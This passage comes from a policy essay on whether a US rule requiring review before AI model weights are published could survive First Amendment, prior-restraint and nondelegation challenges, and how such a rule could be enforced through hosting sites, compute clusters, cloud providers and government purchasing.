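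Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first let security partners test the model, then gave other users hosted access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations in 2026. Yet the same model turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Publication might still have been reasonable if other available models could do the same, or if defenders had gained more than attackers. But the framework includes no test results for GLM-5.3 and sets no score that would have stopped its release.

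Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage and what evidence should stop it. A regulator would have to decide both before the first stage began, when neither side knew the results.

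## Could a ban on unreviewed weights be lawful and enforced?

A regulator with good tests would still need the legal power to stop a developer from publishing weights, and a way to deal with those who publish anyway. In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The argument against a ban is that publishing weights is speech, that requiring official approval before someone speaks is a prior restraint, and that the government can hardly ever justify one. Lawyers dispute every step, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether even ordinary software is speech.

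### Are weights speech?

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed an export licence, even for his paper explaining the method. He sued and won. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. The opinion doesn't bind other courts, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case but never reheard it.

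Nobody writes or reads weights number by number. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare them to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, translated from the source code that programmers write. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. The Bernstein court gave no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people used it to express anything, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the court refused to protect it. In 2001 another appeals court, ruling on a program that unlocked DVDs, presumed that both source code and object code could be speech when one programmer sent them to another.

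The most recent big case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. The federal government made the company take the files down in 2013, then settled in 2018 and let it publish them. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts how the dispute continued in New Jersey, which made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed gun makers.

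In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) rejected the idea that all code is speech, noting that physical acts such as kicking someone can also communicate ideas. A publisher has to show that the particular use of the code expresses ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

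Defense Distributed lost because its complaint hardly explained what the gun files were or what they expressed, and the company turned down a chance to add more. The court didn't decide that such files fall outside the First Amendment. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about code (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will take the case.

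Most releases of weights look functional under Krause's test, because users load the file into a computer to run the model. She compares code to aeronautical charts, which are full of information but treated by courts as products, and the comparison fits weights fairly well. But a university group that publishes weights with a paper, so that colleagues can study how the model handles grammar, is communicating with other experts much as Bernstein was. A court could therefore protect one release and not another, which would be awkward for a regulator that has to apply the same rule to both.

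Daniel Castro disagrees in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, arguing that models are information products, closer to software, publishing or speech than to medicines, and that American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first. A 1983 Supreme Court decision also supports protecting the tools of speech, since it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model, so a developer could argue that restricting the model restricts its users' speech. Castro's preference for punishment afterwards is less convincing, because a lawsuit can't retrieve the weights after release.

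### What a lawful review would need

If weights are speech, a duty to get approval before publishing them is a prior restraint, which is not always unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema operator who had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. It held that a state could require films to be submitted in advance only if the censor had to prove that the film wasn't protected speech, any ban before a court ruling was brief, and the court decided promptly.

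The export rules in Bernstein had none of these safeguards. Officials asked whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which could mean almost anything. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. The White House's unpublished framework would probably fare as badly if it became compulsory.

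Suppose a developer submits weights on 1 March for a 30-day review. If *Freedman* applied, the reviewer would have to allow publication by 31 March or ask a judge to forbid it, even if the review was unfinished. The law could make the developer wait for the judge's decision, but only briefly.

The reviewer would also have to prove that the weights were dangerous, whereas a drug company has to prove that its own product works. Putting the burden on the reviewer conflicts with the caution that irreversible releases seem to call for. In the example where a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as a safe one did good, it made sense to hold back weights with a 1.16 percent chance of being dangerous, but no judge would accept a chance that small as proof of danger.

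The Supreme Court has relaxed these safeguards for permits that don't depend on what a speaker says, such as those for rallies in a Chicago park. Such permits still need clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. A court's classification of the review would determine what else the government would have to show.

| How a court might see the rule | What the government would have to show |
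|---|---|
| Weights are a functional product and not speech | A rational reason for the rule |
| Weights are speech, but the rule targets what they do | An important aim, without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| The rule targets what the model can say | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule |
| The rule works like a court order against a single publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

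A test of whether a model can break into a network would probably fall in the second row, where the government won the DVD case. A test of whether it explains how to make a virus could fall in the third, because the dangerous output is text. Mark and Scher think the government could still win there. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law to designated terrorist groups and did not require proof that an attack was near. But that ban covered work with or for the groups and left people free to speak independently. Posting weights publicly looks more like independent speech.

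The last row is the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. The government would have a similar problem with weights if an equally dangerous model were already online, because a judge would reasonably ask what the ban would achieve.

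### Why drugs are easier and advertisements aren't

Selling a drug or running a reactor is conduct, so the FDA and the NRC can forbid these activities without stopping anyone from expressing an idea. A drug company has a speech claim only when the FDA restricts what it says about the drug. But investment advertisements consist of words, and Rule 2210 would be censorship if the government applied it to newspaper editorials.

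The rule is easier to defend for advertisements because courts give commercial speech less protection, and none when it is misleading. In 1980 the Supreme Court suggested that the usual doctrine of prior restraint might not apply to advertising. The rule is also easier to defend because FINRA is a private body, and the First Amendment restrains only the government.

*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) shows where this leniency may end. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory business after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC tried to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because it found that the law on investment advisers didn't cover genuine newsletters giving the same general advice to every reader. The majority therefore didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional. Three justices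 would have held that it violated the First Amendment.

Open weights resemble Lowe's newsletter more than a broker's brochure because the developer offers everyone the same file, and the file isn't a proposal to sell something. Courts might treat an AI reviewer as leniently as FINRA when it checks a company's marketing claims, but probably not when it decides whether the company can publish a model.

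### Who may refuse permission?

Even if weights aren't speech, an official needs legal authority to block their release. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't settle a matter of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly given it the power. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 2022 when it ruled that the EPA couldn't make power companies shift from coal to other sources. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

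Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to approve models and that Congress would have to pass a new law. President Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, whose purpose is to secure supplies for defence. They think the Act might support, at most, a duty to report large training runs. Export-control law, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, is a stronger candidate for legal authority over hosted models. But export rules generally exempt published technology. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule controlling exports of the most powerful models' weights left out published weights, and the department abandoned the rule four months later.

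A new law would also need to let the agency write rules quickly. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. Together, these steps can take up to eight months, not counting drafting. Congress could exempt the agency from some of them, and probably should for AI.

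Having a private body review weights creates another legal problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the law to 1936, when the Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let large coal producers help set their smaller competitors' wages and hours. Four years later, the Court accepted a revised law under which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. In 2025, it upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the company's recommendations had no effect until an agency approved them, even if the agency approved every one.

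A private body that enforces rules by itself is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Congress let a private authority investigate and fine people in horse racing, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission. One federal appeals court ruled this unconstitutional in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026)) because penalties could take effect before the commission reviewed them. Another appeals court had upheld the law. Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict.

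FINRA has survived a similar challenge, though with a new limit on its power to expel firms. It accused Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, of overcharging and misusing customers' assets, and in 2022 a hearing panel ordered the firm expelled and told it to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, the regulator accused it of violating a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and began a faster process to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine that way until the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules accordingly, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

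Judge Beryl Howell then dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit on 23 April 2026. She found that FINRA is private and answers to the SEC, which can change its rules and reverse its penalties. One claim, about the right to a jury, has to go straight to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). The article also quotes Dochtor Kennedy, who represents brokers in similar cases and calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on evidence FINRA gathered.

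Private experts at an AI body modelled on FINRA could test models and make recommendations, but a government agency should issue each refusal. A refusal would halt a release at once, much as expulsion would have shut Alpine out of its business, so agency review afterwards might come too late. The coal case is also a reason not to let closed developers on the board vote on a rival's open model. If weights are also speech, a judge might have to rule after the agency does, and 30 days would be very little time to run the tests, reach the agency's decision and prepare a court case.

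### Weights from anywhere

A ban on unreviewed weights would be harder to enforce than drug or reactor approval. The FDA can rely on pharmacies to keep most unapproved drugs off the shelves, and nobody can hide a power reactor, but weights can be posted anonymously or from a server in any country. A popular model would spread at least as fast as Defense Distributed's first 3D-printable gun files did in 2013. People downloaded those files about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department ordered them removed, and other sites kept copies online.

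American companies already depend on weights that no American reviewer could have blocked. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a widely used coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but only after a user spotted the Chinese model's name in the software. Stanford researchers found that 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models.

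Companies with lawyers and offices would comply with a ban on using unreviewed models, but they would have to replace working software while criminals kept using the same models. A ban on downloading would raise a separate First Amendment problem, because American users have speech rights even if foreign developers do not. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because they had a right to receive it.

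The government could instead regulate the companies that distribute weights or supply computing power. For a domestic rule, large training clusters would be the most useful target. They use as much electricity as a town and usually belong to a few known companies, so an agency could require their owners to report big training runs. The agency would then know which American models to expect for review. It would miss models trained abroad and fine-tuning that takes little computing power, and it would have to keep lowering the reporting threshold as training became more efficient.

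Most people get open weights from a handful of hosting sites, and the largest, Hugging Face, is American. An order to remove a model would stop casual users and make the model harder for companies to find. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and file-sharing networks have no central server to shut down. The French company Mistral has released models by posting a file-sharing link, and Meta's LLaMA spread the same way after it leaked.

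Cloud companies are a better point of control for the largest models, which need more chips than most users own. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their catalogues within about ten days of its release, and a regulator could forbid them to list unreviewed weights. It would be harder to stop a customer who rents a bare machine and loads the file privately. The cloud company could search for the file's digital fingerprint, but the customer could alter the fingerprint by changing a single weight. Smaller models can also run on a laptop, without a cloud company.

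Restricting government purchases would need the least new law, because an agency can usually decide what software to buy. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025. If contractors also had to avoid unreviewed models in government work, many would find it simpler to avoid them everywhere. This would give developers who want American business customers a reason to submit their models for review. It would not deter hackers, or developers who don't care who uses their models.

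### Only the obedient?

Castro concludes that pre-approval would burden American companies while people kept downloading foreign models. He compares it to limits on encryption, which would weaken mainstream American products while determined criminals switched to other products. He is mostly right about models that only match what is already available. The leading open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, and an American veto would not stop an attacker from getting any of them.

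The usual reply is that hardly anyone can train a frontier model, so a regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen organisations worldwide rather than millions of anonymous programmers. Those in the United States have bank accounts, employees and executives that a court can reach. Nearly all of them would obey a clear law, and an anonymous group is unlikely to get ahead of them except by theft.

A ban would be most useful when an American developer is about to publish a model well beyond what anyone can already download. Refusing release could then keep the new ability from the public until a foreign developer caught up, which at the recent pace might take several months. Hospitals and software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses. The government would also have its best case in court then, because the harm would be new and the ban might prevent it. Keeping the ability private for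 longer would require China to agree, or at least its leading developers to hold back the same abilities.
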